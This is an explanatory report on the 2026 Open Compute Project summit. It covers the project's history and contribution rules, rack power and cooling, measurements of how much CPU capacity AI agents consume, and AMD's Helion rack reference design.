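# AMD Helion and the Intel and Nvidia data center announcements at the OCP Global Summit 2026

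## What is the OCP Global Summit, and what was announced there?

The Open Compute Project (OCP) is a nonprofit foundation through which companies publish designs for data center hardware, including servers, the cabinets that hold them, power supplies, cooling equipment and network switches. The OCP Global Summit is its annual conference. At the 2026 summit, in San Jose, California, the chip designers AMD, Intel and Nvidia presented hardware and software for AI data centers. They aimed several of these products at agentic AI, in which a model works through a task in many steps, calling tools and running code as it goes.

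### Origins of the Open Compute Project

The Open Compute Project (OCP) began with a data center in Prineville, Oregon, which a small team of engineers at Facebook (now Meta) started designing from the ground up in 2009, according to the project's own history. Facebook launched OCP on 7 April 2011 and released the specifications and mechanical drawings for Prineville's servers, power supplies, racks and battery backup (Facebook, 2011). The company reported that the site used 38 percent less energy than its existing facilities for the same work and cost 24 percent less to build. Cooling and power conversion added 7 percent to the energy the computers used, compared with 50 percent at the older sites (a power usage effectiveness of 1.07, against 1.5). Because Facebook bought servers and did not sell them, it lost little by giving the designs away and stood to gain if more manufacturers built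 to them.

Accounts of who founded the project with Meta differ slightly. The trade publication Data Center Knowledge lists Intel, the hosting company Rackspace, Goldman Sachs and Sun Microsystems co-founder Andy Bechtolsheim. A ten-year retrospective on the Open Compute Project blog lists Fidelity Investments instead of Goldman Sachs. Both financial firms endorsed the launch in 2011. AMD and Intel had already worked with Facebook on the original hardware, but AMD joined OCP's board only in 2025, together with Nvidia and the processor designer Arm, according to Huang and Hsiao's *Beyond the rack*.

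### What a contribution involves

The Open Compute Project's *How to Contribute* describes the steps for contributing a specification. A company first sends an abstract to the leaders of the relevant OCP project (servers, networking and cooling each have their own) and signs a licence agreement. It then writes the specification on an OCP template, presents it to the project's members and revises it in response to their comments. If the project leaders approve the specification, it goes to the Steering Committee, where a majority of representatives must also approve it. After a 30-day opt-out period, which the contributor may waive, OCP staff publish the specification in a public database.

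The opt-out probably concerns patents. OCP adapted its preferred licence from Open Web Foundation agreements. The original gives a signer 45 days to reconsider a contribution in light of its patents and to retract its promises (Rosen, Rudin and colleagues, 2011, *FAQ for Contributors, Supporters, Implementers and Users of Open Specifications*).

Those promises are a contributor's main concession. Under the Open Compute Project's *Operating Structure and Policy* (2024), the company keeps its intellectual property, but every licence in use at OCP lets others use and modify the contributed material without a fee. Under the Open Web Foundation's version, the signer also promises not to enforce patents against anyone who implements the specification, as long as the document describes the patented function in detail and the implementer builds all the required portions. The promise binds only those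 who sign, so a patent holder outside the process can still sue.

Under the Open Compute Project's *Intellectual Property Rights Management Policy* (2015), contributors provide their work as is, without warranty, and can withdraw a proposed specification at any time before approval. OCP's "reference architecture" category is stricter, requiring the contributor to supply test documentation and warrant that the system works as documented. A company does not take on that duty merely by calling its own product a reference design.

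OCP has loosened its rules on whether contributors must also bring something to market. According to Facebook's *ELI5 Open Compute Project advancing hardware technologies through open source* (2021), OCP at that time accepted a specification only if it had a viable route to market. A year later, OCP announced a new process because, according to the Open Compute Project's *Evolving OCP Contribution Process*, the old one assumed that a specification always led to a product, which no longer matched how members worked.

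The new process has three levels, which the 2024 policy illustrates with housing. A base specification sets the footprint and doors of a dwelling. A design specification settles whether it is a house or a condominium, and a product specification adds plumbing and wiring in enough detail for several builders to produce functionally identical copies. A company can take part at the first level without writing a product specification. Certification of finished products is a separate, optional step. A buyer can therefore infer from the word "contributed" that a design document exists and that others may use it once OCP has published it. The buyer can't infer the price, delivery date or volume, or even that OCP has approved the contribution, since a company can announce one on the day it submits it.

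### The 2026 summit

The summit ran from 12 to 15 October 2026 at the San Jose McEnery Convention Center. In *6 Big Intel, AMD And Nvidia AI Data Center Announcements*, an article for the trade magazine CRN, Martin (2026) wrote that attendance was "reportedly" a record 15,000. That figure comes from a preview the research firm 650 Group published before the event, so it is more a forecast than a count. It is plausible, since the 2025 summit drew over 11,000 people and the organizer declared the 2026 event full, saying it would refuse entry to anyone without a registration, including people who had already booked travel.

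According to *OCP 2026 shifts AI competition from chips to rack-scale systems* (Liang, 2026), the subject matter has also shifted from open server hardware to open AI infrastructure, in which companies design processors, racks, power and cooling together. Readers therefore need some vocabulary from each of these fields to follow the announcements.

### Processors and racks

A CPU (central processing unit) is a computer's general-purpose processor. It runs the operating system and ordinary programs, where each step often depends on the result of the previous one. Each CPU contains cores, independent processing units that can work on different tasks at the same time. A server CPU can now have several hundred cores.

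A GPU (graphics processing unit) has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Neural networks consist largely of such arithmetic, so GPUs do most of the computation for training (adjusting a model's parameters on data) and inference (running the trained model to produce output). When an agent runs code or searches files between those outputs, CPUs do most of that work.

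Servers sit in a rack, a cabinet that also supplies their power, cooling and network connections. Manufacturers used to fill racks with separate machines, but for AI they increasingly design the whole rack as one system because the processors must exchange data quickly and their combined heat has become hard to remove.

Engineers measure that problem in kilowatts per rack. An average American home draws a little over one kilowatt. One aim of Open Rack v3, OCP's current rack standard, is to support up to 30 kilowatts per rack, according to the electrical equipment maker Eaton. The manufacturer nVent sells an Open Rack v3 rack that supports up to 120 kilowatts, according to *Rack Meets Requirements of OCP’s Open Rack Version 3* in Cabling Installation & Maintenance. Nvidia's latest rack specification allows for 250 kilowatts, according to *Nvidia backs open standards for AI factory builds*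 (Mitchell, 2026).

Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat. In an air-cooled server, fans blow room air across metal fins on the chips. In the most common form of liquid cooling, coolant flows through a metal plate pressed against the chip and carries the heat out of the rack through pipes. Liquid removes far more heat from a small space, but the building needs pumps, pipes and heat exchangers, which many existing data centers lack. Facebook (2019) warned that some processors and networking chips would soon be too power-dense for air to cool. Air-cooled products still have a market because customers can install them in the buildings they already own.

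### Open Rack v3

Several of the products at the summit follow Open Rack v3 (ORv3), which Meta and Google contributed in 2022. *Open Rack V3 Base Specification* (Charest, Mills and Vorreiter, 2022) is meant to ensure that equipment from one manufacturer fits racks and power systems from another. The standard fixes the interfaces inside the cabinet but not its outer height, width or depth. Equipment can be mounted at a vertical spacing of 48 millimetres, OCP's own unit, or 44.45 millimetres, as in conventional racks. Under the older contribution rules, the specification's approval form asked for a supplier and for general availability within 120 days, and it lists the rack maker Rittal as the supplier.

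Servers draw power from a busbar, a vertical metal conductor at a nominal 48 volts of direct current. Each server plugs directly onto the busbar, and a sensing contact in the connector keeps the server off until it is fully seated, to prevent electrical arcs.

The voltage matters because power is voltage times current. A 120-kilowatt rack needs 2,500 amperes at 48 volts, but would need 10,000 at the 12 volts common in earlier designs. The heat lost in a conductor rises with the square of the current, so quadrupling the voltage cuts the loss to one sixteenth. Even 48 volts becomes awkward as racks draw more power. A 250-kilowatt rack at about 50 volts needs some 5,000 amperes, and Nvidia's new specification includes a busbar that is rated for that current and requires liquid cooling.

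A reference design specifies more than a standard such as ORv3, which does not cover a whole computer. It is a published blueprint, with a chosen set of processors, boards and connections, from which manufacturers build and sell their own versions.

### Kinds of memory

The products differ as much in memory as in processors. To generate text with a language model, a processor repeatedly reads the model's parameters from memory. Memory capacity therefore limits how large a model the processor can hold, and bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver per second, limits how fast the model can answer. The table ranks the four relevant kinds of memory in general terms.

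| Memory | Usual place | Speed | Capacity | Power | Cost per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5 | Plug-in modules beside a server CPU | Moderate | Largest, and easy to expand | Moderate | Usually low |
| LPDDR5X | Phones and laptops, now also servers | Moderate to high | Large | Lowest | Usually near DDR5 |
| GDDR7 | Soldered around a GPU | High | Small | High | Higher than DDR5 |
| HBM | Stacked chips in the same package as the processor | Highest | Medium | Low per bit moved, high in total | Highest |

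These rankings describe the memory chips, and a designer can change the order by how the chips are used. Bandwidth is the speed of each data line multiplied by the number of lines. HBM (high-bandwidth memory) leads because each stack has more than a thousand lines, but slower chips can match faster ones if the designer connects enough of them. According to Martin's comparison, for example, Intel's new GPU carries 480 gigabytes of LPDDR5X, five times the 96 gigabytes of GDDR7 on a competing Nvidia card, at roughly the same bandwidth of 1.5 terabytes per second.

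### The six announcements

Martin picked out six announcements from the summit:

1. Intel gave details of its D-series, a GPU for inference that fits into ordinary air-cooled servers.
2. Intel showed racks from manufacturers such as Asus, Gigabyte and Supermicro that can hold more than 46,000 cores of its Xeon CPUs.
3. AMD introduced Helion, a rack reference design that lets manufacturers adapt the computing hardware to customers who run agents.
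4. AMD showed EPYC Verano, its first server CPU with an interface for LPDDR memory.
5. Nvidia released open-source software for setting up and running AI data centers, as part of a platform it calls DSX.
6. Nvidia contributed designs for the rack and compute trays (the drawers that hold the processors) of Vera Rubin, its newest rack-scale AI system, to OCP.

The products were at very different stages. Customers had samples of Intel's GPU. Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks had been running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle since at least July, according to *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026).

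Martin also chose the list for CRN's audience of resellers and integrators, who supply other businesses with computing equipment, and confined the article to three chip companies. *OPC Global Summit* (Patrizio, 2026) also covers Arm, which released a white paper on how to measure a CPU's contribution to agentic AI. Arm also publicized tests by Signal65 in which Arm's CPU delivered up to twice the performance per rack of AMD's EPYC Turin on selected agent tasks. Turin is the generation before AMD's current server CPU, and the per-rack results came from modelling, so the comparison is weak evidence about the AMD products at the summit.

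Much of the programme covered networking. Meta presented IcePack, its first liquid-cooled network rack, and a switch that handles 102.4 terabits per second, as its engineers Sunkad and Baldonado (2026) describe in *OCP Summit 2026*. Vincent (2026) reports in *OCP 2026* that the discussion also extended to optical links and the construction of sites that draw a gigawatt.

NVIDIA (2026) listed talks by its speakers on cooling fluid, adjusting a data center's demand to the state of the electricity grid, and distributing power at 800 volts of direct current. At 800 volts, the 250-kilowatt rack needs about 310 amperes instead of 5,000. According to 凤凰网's *OCP峰会* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also published a specification that requires large AI sites to stay connected during a grid disturbance and return to nearly full load in under two seconds.

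## Why do AI agents need so many CPUs?

AI agents need CPUs to run the tools they call between a model's outputs, such as test runners, file searches and web page loaders, which are mostly ordinary programs. How many CPUs they need depends heavily on the task. In measurements from 2025 and 2026, tools took 2 to 89 percent of an agent's running time.

### One bug fix, step by step

Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, monitored the processor and memory use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, over 144 runs. In each run the agent had to solve a problem in an existing software project, for example in pydicom, a Python library for medical images. The median run took about eight minutes and went through these steps:

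1. A CPU starts a container, an isolated environment with the project's code and the software it depends on, so that the agent cannot damage the rest of the machine. The container files averaged 3.5 gigabytes. Preparing the container and starting the agent program took 31 to 48 percent of the whole run, during which the GPU had nothing to do for this agent.
2. The agent program, which also runs on a CPU, sends the model a description of the bug and a list of tools. The model writes a command, for example to open a file. This step loads the GPU and its memory. If the GPU is in another data center, the text also crosses a network, but it needs little bandwidth.
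3. The agent program starts a process in the container to carry out the command. Reading or editing a file took under half a second. Shell commands took 4 to 6 seconds on average, and the project's own tests accounted for the largest share of that time. This step loads CPU cores and, in short bursts, memory. The pydicom run averaged 264 megabytes but briefly needed 4,060.
4. The agent program adds the result, such as the error message from a failed test, to the conversation and returns it to the model. The GPU keeps its intermediate results for earlier text in a key-value cache, so it only has to process the new part. This cache takes up GPU memory between commands.
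5. The model writes the next command, and the loop repeats until the model issues no more of them. Early in a run the agent mostly read files, and later it mostly ran commands. In at least 85 percent of runs it repeated the same test command three or more times in a row.

An agent that searches the web goes through the same loop, but during tool calls its CPU spends much of the time waiting for websites to respond.

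### How a slow tool can leave a GPU idle

The model cannot continue a task until the tool it called has finished. The GPU can serve other agents in the meantime, so it sits idle only if too few of them are ready. This can happen when many agents are waiting for the same overloaded CPU.

Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025), at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Intel, which sells CPUs, measured the effect in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*. On a machine with a 72-core Nvidia Grace CPU and an H200 GPU, they ran an agent that summarizes web pages on the CPU and passes the summaries to a model. When they doubled the number of simultaneous requests from 64 to 128, the processes outnumbered the cores and the average summary took 1.9 times as long, while the model's response time barely changed. In another test, with a stream of incoming requests, capping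 the number in progress at 64 instead of 256 raised throughput by a factor of up to 1.7 on the same hardware, so better scheduling can partly substitute for more CPUs.

GPU memory can also be the limit. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems with the Aries Experimentation* (Park, Kondrashov and colleagues, 2026) found that 25 gigabytes could hold the caches of more than 176 ordinary requests but only 40 agent requests, because agents accumulate long histories. While an agent waits for a tool, the system can either keep its cache in memory, taking up space another agent could use, or delete it and have the GPU compute it again later.

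In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) added agents until the memory overflowed. The share of earlier text that the GPU could reuse from its cache fell from about 98 percent to between 17 and 27 percent, and text generation for each request slowed by up to 66 percent. *SAGA* (2026) describes a scheduler that predicts how long each tool call will last and keeps the agent's cache for that time, but the agent still loses its cache if a call is exceptionally long.

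GPUs depend on CPUs even while the model is running, because a CPU first splits the incoming text into tokens, the units that a model reads. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (Adiletta, Ji and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement in which this step took up to 49 percent of the time before the model's first output.

### How running time divides between tools and models

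Raj and colleagues tested five agents on the Grace machine and on a second system with a 64-core Intel Xeon and a less powerful Nvidia GPU, the RTX Pro 6000. The table shows the share of running time that each agent's main tool took.

| Agent's task | Main tool | Xeon and RTX Pro 6000 | Grace and H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from documents | Search of a 115-gigabyte collection | 81–83% | Up to 89% |
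| Chemistry, large molecules | Computing molecular shapes | 85% | 88% |
| Answering questions from the web | Summarizing pages on the CPU | 48–55% | 40–45% |
| Programming exercises | Running code | 25–38% | Up to 65% |
| Mathematics | Remote calculator | About 12% | About 23% |

The figures for mathematics are what remains after subtracting the model's share. In most rows, the tool's share is larger on the machine with the faster GPU, because the model finishes sooner while the tool takes about the same time. Faster GPUs can therefore make the CPU the bottleneck.

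The choice of tools and models pushed some of these shares up. The document search compared each question with the entire collection, while many search systems use an approximate index to examine only part of it. The web agent used a conventional program to write summaries, a job that other agents give to a language model on a GPU. None of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and larger ones would take longer to respond on the same GPU. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026) cites Raj and colleagues for a higher tool share, up to 90.6 percent, probably from the earlier version of their paper.

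Yuan and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They ran Claude Code on five sets of tasks, using models of 27 and 31 billion parameters on two Nvidia H100 GPUs. Tools took only 2 to 29 percent of the running time, and the model took the rest. The tools' share was lowest in data analysis tasks and highest in general research tasks, where the agent often had to load web pages. In software engineering it was 17.7 percent. The team came from the University of Illinois, Gimlet Labs and Intel, and Souvik Kundu of Intel worked on both papers, so studies involving CPU makers don't always favor CPUs.

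Results for coding vary even though the agents do similar work. Park and colleagues found that tools took 13 to 48 percent of the time across three agent programs and several sets of tasks, with the highest share in command-line work. Their team included employees of AMD, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, which funded the study along with Singapore's Ministry of Education. Zheng and colleagues found that tools took 13 to 24 percent of the time for a bug fix, or 55 to 60 percent counting the time needed to start the container and the agent. An operator who keeps containers ready would avoid much of that startup delay but use more memory and storage.

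*Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) separates the time agents spend running tools locally from the time they spend waiting for remote services. Microsoft Research Asia and several South Korean government programs funded the study. The agents used Google's Gemini 3 Flash over the internet, while their tools ran on a rented machine with 24 virtual CPUs. Local work took 62 percent of the time in document retrieval and 39 percent in coding, but only 10.5 percent in web search, where waiting for web services took 49 percent. Web search was among the slowest tasks but used the least CPU, so a long tool call does not by itself show that an agent needs more cores.

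### Energy

Raj and colleagues measured energy only on the Grace machine. They counted dynamic energy, the amount a processor uses beyond what it draws when idle. The CPU accounted for 61 percent of it in document retrieval and up to 60 percent in chemistry. In coding, its share was 10 to 16 percent with a few simultaneous requests and 33 percent with 128. In mathematics, where the calculator ran on someone else's computers, the CPU's share stayed below 20 percent.

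The team calculated the CPU's power by subtracting the GPU's power from that of the module containing both chips, so the figure probably includes the CPU's memory as well. The Grace CPU drew 140 watts when idle, and the H200 GPU drew 142. A data center that keeps spare CPUs ready for bursts of agent activity therefore also pays for the electricity they use while they wait.

### Why many agents need many cores

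A single agent rarely makes good use of a large CPU. In the runs that Zheng and colleagues monitored, average CPU use was 8 to 13 percent of one core, with brief peaks above one and a half cores. Adiletta and colleagues, at Brown University, replayed recorded coding tasks on an eight-core section of an Intel desktop processor. Giving one agent four cores instead of one made the median task less than 5 percent faster. Raising the clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz, with all eight cores available, made it 15 percent faster. With eight agents running at once, the same increase brought a 34 percent gain. Faster cores help an individual agent more than additional cores do, and large numbers of cores are useful mainly when many agents run at once.

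The benefit of adding CPU cores again depends on the task. Choi and colleagues sent agents a new request every two seconds and raised the number of cores for the agents' tools from two to eight. Document retrieval became 13 times faster, because requests had been queuing for the CPU. Coding became 1.9 times faster, and web search hardly changed. When the team made the model respond three times more slowly, the gain for coding shrank to 9 percent, because fewer tools ran at the same time.

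### A worked example

The following estimate shows how these quantities combine. Suppose that a rack holds 72 GPUs and that each serves 20 agents, close to the median of 22 simultaneous requests that Park and colleagues observed on one H100. The rack then serves 1,440 agents. In each step, the model takes 10 seconds to write a command, and a tool then keeps one or more cores busy for a certain time. Because demand comes in bursts, the operator buys enough cores for them to be busy 60 percent of the time on average. The number of cores needed is:

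agents × tool time ÷ (tool time + model time) × cores per tool ÷ 0.6

A coding agent with tool calls of 5 seconds, in line with Zheng and colleagues' average for shell commands, uses a core for a third of its running time. The 1,440 agents keep 480 cores busy, so the operator needs 800. Changing the assumptions gives very different answers:

| Kind of work | Model time per step | Tool time per step | Cores per tool | Cores needed per agent | Cores needed for 1,440 agents |
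|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light tools, such as reading files | 10 s | 0.5 s | 1 | 0.08 | 115 |
| Coding | 10 s | 5 s | 1 | 0.56 | 800 |
| Coding with a model twice as fast | 5 s | 5 s | 1 | 0.83 | 1,200 |
| Heavy tools, such as simulations | 10 s | 20 s | 2 | 2.2 | 3,200 |

AMD's current server CPUs have up to 256 cores. At that size, the light workload fits on one CPU, the coding workload needs four, and the heavy workload needs thirteen. Intel has proposed rating racks by the number of agents they can run instead of by their cores, but that number means little without a stated workload, because the same 800 cores could support about 10,000 agents with light tools or 360 with heavy ones.

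The estimate for coding is probably too high, because it assumes that a tool keeps its core fully busy, while real tools also wait for disks and networks. If each agent used 8 to 13 percent of a core on average, as in Zheng and colleagues' runs, 1,440 agents would need only about 180 to 320 cores.

But operators often reserve more than the average. *Beyond Energy* (2026) describes a test in which each agent's container received 1.5 logical cores and 12 gigabytes of memory. A physical core can usually handle two instruction streams at once, and each stream counts as a logical core. For 1,440 agents, that comes to 2,160 logical cores, or 1,080 physical ones, and about 17 terabytes of memory.

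Memory may run out before cores do. Zheng and colleagues calculated that a machine with 24 cores and 128 gigabytes of memory could hold only 32 to 64 agents if each reserved enough for its peak, and that these agents would use less than 36 percent of the CPU's capacity. A CPU for agents therefore needs plenty of memory per core, or software that shares memory among agents whose peaks come at different times.

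In *SwarmX*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested their scheduling software on a production system run by the Chinese company Tencent, using nearly 1,000 GPUs and about a million CPU cores. That is roughly 1,000 cores per GPU, while even the heavy workload in the table requires only 44. The ratio is a poor guide to what agents require, because many of Tencent's cores probably serve other purposes and the paper elsewhere gives the number of cores as several million.

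### Evidence of a shortage

By the middle of 2026, buyers were competing for server CPUs. James (2026) reported in *Intel and AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese customers* that the two companies had signed long-term agreements as prices rose by more than 40 percent. The agreements reportedly guarantee volumes for about a year, and in some cases for two years or longer, but don't fix the price. Hsiao (2026) noted in *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity* that suppliers had once reserved such terms for the parts of the market where supply was shortest. According to ServerNews' *На фоне скачка цен Intel и AMD подписали с китайскими клиентами долгосрочные* (2026), the story came from Reuters, which relied on people familiar with the negotiations. The other two articles appeared a day earlier and probably draw on the same Reuters report, so the three count as a single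 piece of evidence.

Morgan (2026), in *AMD Catches The Agentic AI Wave And Will Ride It Up Masterfully*, wrote that sudden demand for agents' isolated environments had caught AMD unprepared and let all CPU makers sell out at prices of their choosing. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told investors to expect the company's EPYC server CPU business to grow by over 80 percent in the second half of 2026 and by over 70 percent in 2027. She said AMD had secured slightly more than enough manufacturing capacity to meet these targets. AMD forecasts that the server CPU market will exceed $200 billion by 2030.

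Stokel-Walker also attributes the surge in CPU demand to agents (*Demand for data center CPUs has surged, and AI agents are responsible*, 2026). *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) provides evidence of heavy agent use outside the industry, from a research computing cluster at Harvard University. In a comparison with human users, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex submitted most of the jobs and used 29.1 percent of the CPU core-hours and 42.7 percent of the GPU-hours. Researchers would have submitted some of these jobs themselves, so not all of this is new demand. The larger GPU share also shows that agents can start work on GPUs as well as CPUs.

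### Reasons to doubt the forecasts

AMD sells into the market it is forecasting, and its customers and investors act on its forecasts. Its growth figures also combine higher prices with higher volumes. If prices rose by 40 percent, revenue growth of 80 percent would mean only about 29 percent more CPUs. This is only an illustration, because the reported price rise concerns Chinese customers, but Morgan confirms that AMD's average selling prices and unit shipments are both rising. Since the Chinese agreements don't fix prices, revenue could fall once supply catches up, even if customers buy every CPU they have promised to. Buyers who fear a shortage also have reason to order more than they currently need, which would make demand look stronger than it is and reduce later orders.

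Many of the CPUs already serving agents do little most of the time. Park and colleagues found that the CPUs in agents' containers were idle more than 80 percent of the time, and recordings from 100 containers on a commercial platform showed a similar pattern of short bursts. In *AOS-Bench*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents manage a stream of tasks on a shared machine. The agents' median CPU use stayed below 30 percent of the available cores even while tasks were waiting, so the same hardware could have done more work with better management.

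Software may recover part of this capacity. Huang and colleagues' scheduler handled up to twice as many requests as Tencent's previous one with the same response-time target. Choi and colleagues shortened the average task by 32 percent while keeping the total at six cores. They moved one core from web search to document retrieval and stopped the retrieval agent from running more tools at once than it had cores.

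Shutting down idle containers is harder. Park and colleagues calculated that, at Amazon's prices, closing a container after every tool call would cut the charge for running it by 65 percent. But the agent's files and memory have to be kept until the next call, and repeatedly saving and restoring them would raise the total bill to 4.9 times that of a container that runs throughout. With an ideal method of saving and restoring, the total would be about a third of the bill for a container that runs throughout.

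Operators may need many CPUs even if average use is low. In Choi and colleagues' tests, document retrieval used every available core at just one request per second. If a shortage of cores during such bursts leaves expensive GPUs waiting, an operator can save money overall by keeping CPUs that are idle for most of the day. Faster models would strengthen the case for these extra CPUs, because agents would return to their tools sooner.

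## What is AMD Helion?

AMD Helion is a reference design for racks that run AI agents. AMD announced it on 12 October 2026, the first day of the summit. AMD leaves it to other manufacturers to build and sell the machines, and gave two examples of what they could build. One is a rack with up to 32,768 CPU cores and no GPUs, for operators of very large data centers. The other combines CPUs with up to 16 GPUs, for companies that want to run agents and models in the same rack.

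### The blueprint

*AMD Helion brings agentic AI compute at rack scale* (Gibson, 2026) appears to reproduce a press release in which AMD describes Helion as an open blueprint based on an OCP specification, meaning the standard for the cabinet. AMD plans to contribute Helion's own specification to OCP but has not yet done so, and the announcement does not mean that OCP has approved the design.

The cabinet is an Open Rack v3 with 44 units of mounting space, according to ServerNews' *AMD «загнала» ИИ-агентов в стойку Helion* (2026). At 48 millimetres per unit, the mounting space is about 2.1 metres high. Killian's *AMD Unveils Helion Racks With 32,768 Zen 6 EPYC Cores* (2026) also lists Open Rack v3, with a width of 21 inches inside and roughly 24 outside. Tom's Hardware's *AMD debuts Helion reference design for agentic AI servers* lists Open Rack v4, but version 3 is more likely because Killian's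 article includes AMD's own general specifications sheet.

Manufacturers can vary this cabinet's CPU model and number of GPUs, and can choose air or liquid cooling. Dan McNamara, who runs AMD's computing and enterprise AI business, justified the flexibility by saying that agentic AI "is not a single workload". The measurements of agents support his point, because tools took anywhere from 2 to 89 percent of the running time.

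AMD also promises that customers can deploy Helion in their existing infrastructure. An air-cooled version avoids the pumps and pipes of liquid cooling, but the building must still supply enough electricity, and a customer with conventional 19-inch cabinets would need space for new ones. An air-cooled CPU rack needs about 60 kilowatts, according to EconoTimes' *AMD's Helion Range Has More Than 10 Certified Rack Models* (2026).

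### EPYC Venice

The CPU-only rack uses EPYC Venice, AMD's sixth generation of server CPUs, which the company launched in July 2026. The largest model, the EPYC 9996, has 256 cores of AMD's Zen 6 design. Tom's Hardware attributes Helion's maximum to this model, which gives the number of chips:

32,768 cores ÷ 256 cores per chip = 128 chips

The chips have to fit closely together. If a quarter of the 44 units held power supplies and network switches, each of the remaining 33 would need to hold about four CPUs along with their memory. The maximum applies only to a rack full of the largest model, so a customer who chooses chips with fewer but faster cores would get a lower total. An air-cooled rack will probably hold fewer chips than a liquid-cooled one.

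AMD says Venice has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second and 1.7 times the performance of the previous generation, Turin. Much of that gain comes from Venice having a third more cores than Turin, which had up to 192. If the comparison is between the largest models, each core is about 28 percent faster (1.7 ÷ 1.33). The gain for an agent depends on which tools it runs.

With all 256 cores busy, each Venice core's share of the bandwidth is 6.25 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's Vera CPU has 88 cores and 1.2 terabytes per second of bandwidth, according to NAND Research (2026), or about 13.6 gigabytes per second per core. The difference matters for tools that read a lot of data. If all cores were equally busy, a Venice core would need at least 18 seconds to read the 115-gigabyte document collection from Raj and colleagues' tests, and a Vera core would need at least 8. For an agent that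 mostly edits files and runs short tests, the number of cores probably matters more than bandwidth per core.

AMD bases its argument for Venice on that number. According to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026), the chips support the most agents per watt, per dollar and per rack. This claim, like Intel's proposal to rate racks by agents, means little without a stated workload.

### The CPU-only rack

AMD designed the CPU-only rack for hyperscale operators, the companies that run the largest data centers. 박 (2026) explains in *AMD, AI 에이전트용 서버 랙 공개…CPU·GPU 필요에 따라 조합* that the rack runs AI agents while separate systems run the models.

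Each agent's container, which holds the project's files and running programs, stays on one of Helion's CPUs. Every model call goes over the network to a GPU rack that holds the model and the key-value cache. The rack may be in the same building or elsewhere.

The separation lets an operator add CPUs when tools become the bottleneck and GPUs when the model does. The GPUs also do not have to come from AMD, because a model call is an ordinary network request. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said at the summit that data centers would need a mix of CPUs, GPUs and special-purpose chips.

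Every step requires a network trip, but sending the text adds little delay. A conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up roughly half a megabyte, and a round trip within a data center usually takes less than a millisecond, while the model may need several seconds to write its next command.

Starting the containers produces much more traffic. At the previous section's estimate of 0.56 cores per coding agent, a full rack could run about 59,000 agents. If each task lasted eight minutes and began with copying 3.5 gigabytes of container files to the rack, the copying would require about 3.4 terabits per second. Keeping common files on the rack would reduce this traffic.

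Helion's network should be able to carry that load. According to Thomas (2026), in *AMD unveils Helion as agentic AI fuels demand for data center CPUs*, AMD lists a bandwidth of up to 102 terabits per second but has not said how it calculated the figure. ServerNews gives 102.4 terabits per second and attributes it to the all-in-one rack. The figure is probably the capacity of one large network switch, since the switch Meta presented at the summit has the same capacity. Such a switch can provide 128 connections of 800 gigabits per second, which would be one for each CPU in a full rack. However, the figure may reflect only the switch's capacity and not how much data the servers can send.

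Memory is a more serious constraint. Helion's 32,768 cores provide 65,536 logical cores. At 1.5 logical cores and 12 gigabytes per container, as in *Beyond Energy*, those are enough for about 43,700 containers, which would need 524 terabytes of memory, or 4.1 terabytes per CPU. If agents instead shared memory and averaged 264 megabytes each, as in Zheng and colleagues' pydicom run, 59,000 of them would need only 122 gigabytes per CPU. An operator therefore has to decide how much memory to reserve for each agent before using the core count to estimate how many will fit.

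### The all-in-one rack

The all-in-one rack has three kinds of servers, or nodes. CPU nodes run the agents, GPU nodes run the models, and general-purpose nodes can run the databases and business applications that the agents use. AMD aims this version at enterprises, which may want to keep their data on premises and may have too few agents to fill a rack of 128 CPUs.

Its GPU is the Instinct MI350P, a card that plugs into a standard expansion slot. According to AMD's specifications, each card has 144 gigabytes of HBM3E, a recent version of HBM, with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, and draws up to 600 watts. Sixteen cards together have 2.3 terabytes of memory and draw up to 9.6 kilowatts.

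A model with 260 billion parameters takes up 130 gigabytes in FP4, a format that stores each parameter in four bits, or half a byte, so it fits on one card. In FP8, which uses a full byte per parameter, the model takes up 260 gigabytes and needs at least two cards.

Such a model leaves only 14 gigabytes for the key-value caches of all the agents on the card. Park and colleagues measured 25 gigabytes of cache for 40 agent requests. At that rate, 14 gigabytes is enough for about 22 requests, and probably fewer, because larger models usually need larger caches. A company that wants many agents on each card will have to choose a smaller model.

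Bandwidth also limits speed. If a model uses all its parameters for every token, the card must read 130 gigabytes per token, which takes 32.5 milliseconds and limits a single request to at most 31 tokens per second. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token. If 20 billion are active, the card reads 10 gigabytes per token and could in theory generate 400 tokens per second. It can also serve several requests each time it reads the parameters, so its total output can be higher than these figures.

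#### The 74 petaflops

Udinmwen (2026), in *AMD is preparing a massive overhaul of the data center rack*, reports a computing speed of 74 petaflops for Helion. One petaflop is a quadrillion arithmetic operations per second. The figure matches the sum of 16 cards' theoretical peaks in FP4:

16 × 4.6 petaflops = 73.6 petaflops

In FP8, peak throughput is half the headline figure, or about 37 petaflops for 16 cards. Neither figure predicts how fast an agent gets its answer, because reading the model's parameters from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic.

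Udinmwen's summary also lists up to 32,768 cores and 16 GPUs for Helion, as though one rack had both. AMD gives that core count for the CPU-only rack. The all-in-one rack uses some of its space for GPU and general-purpose nodes, so it should have considerably fewer cores.

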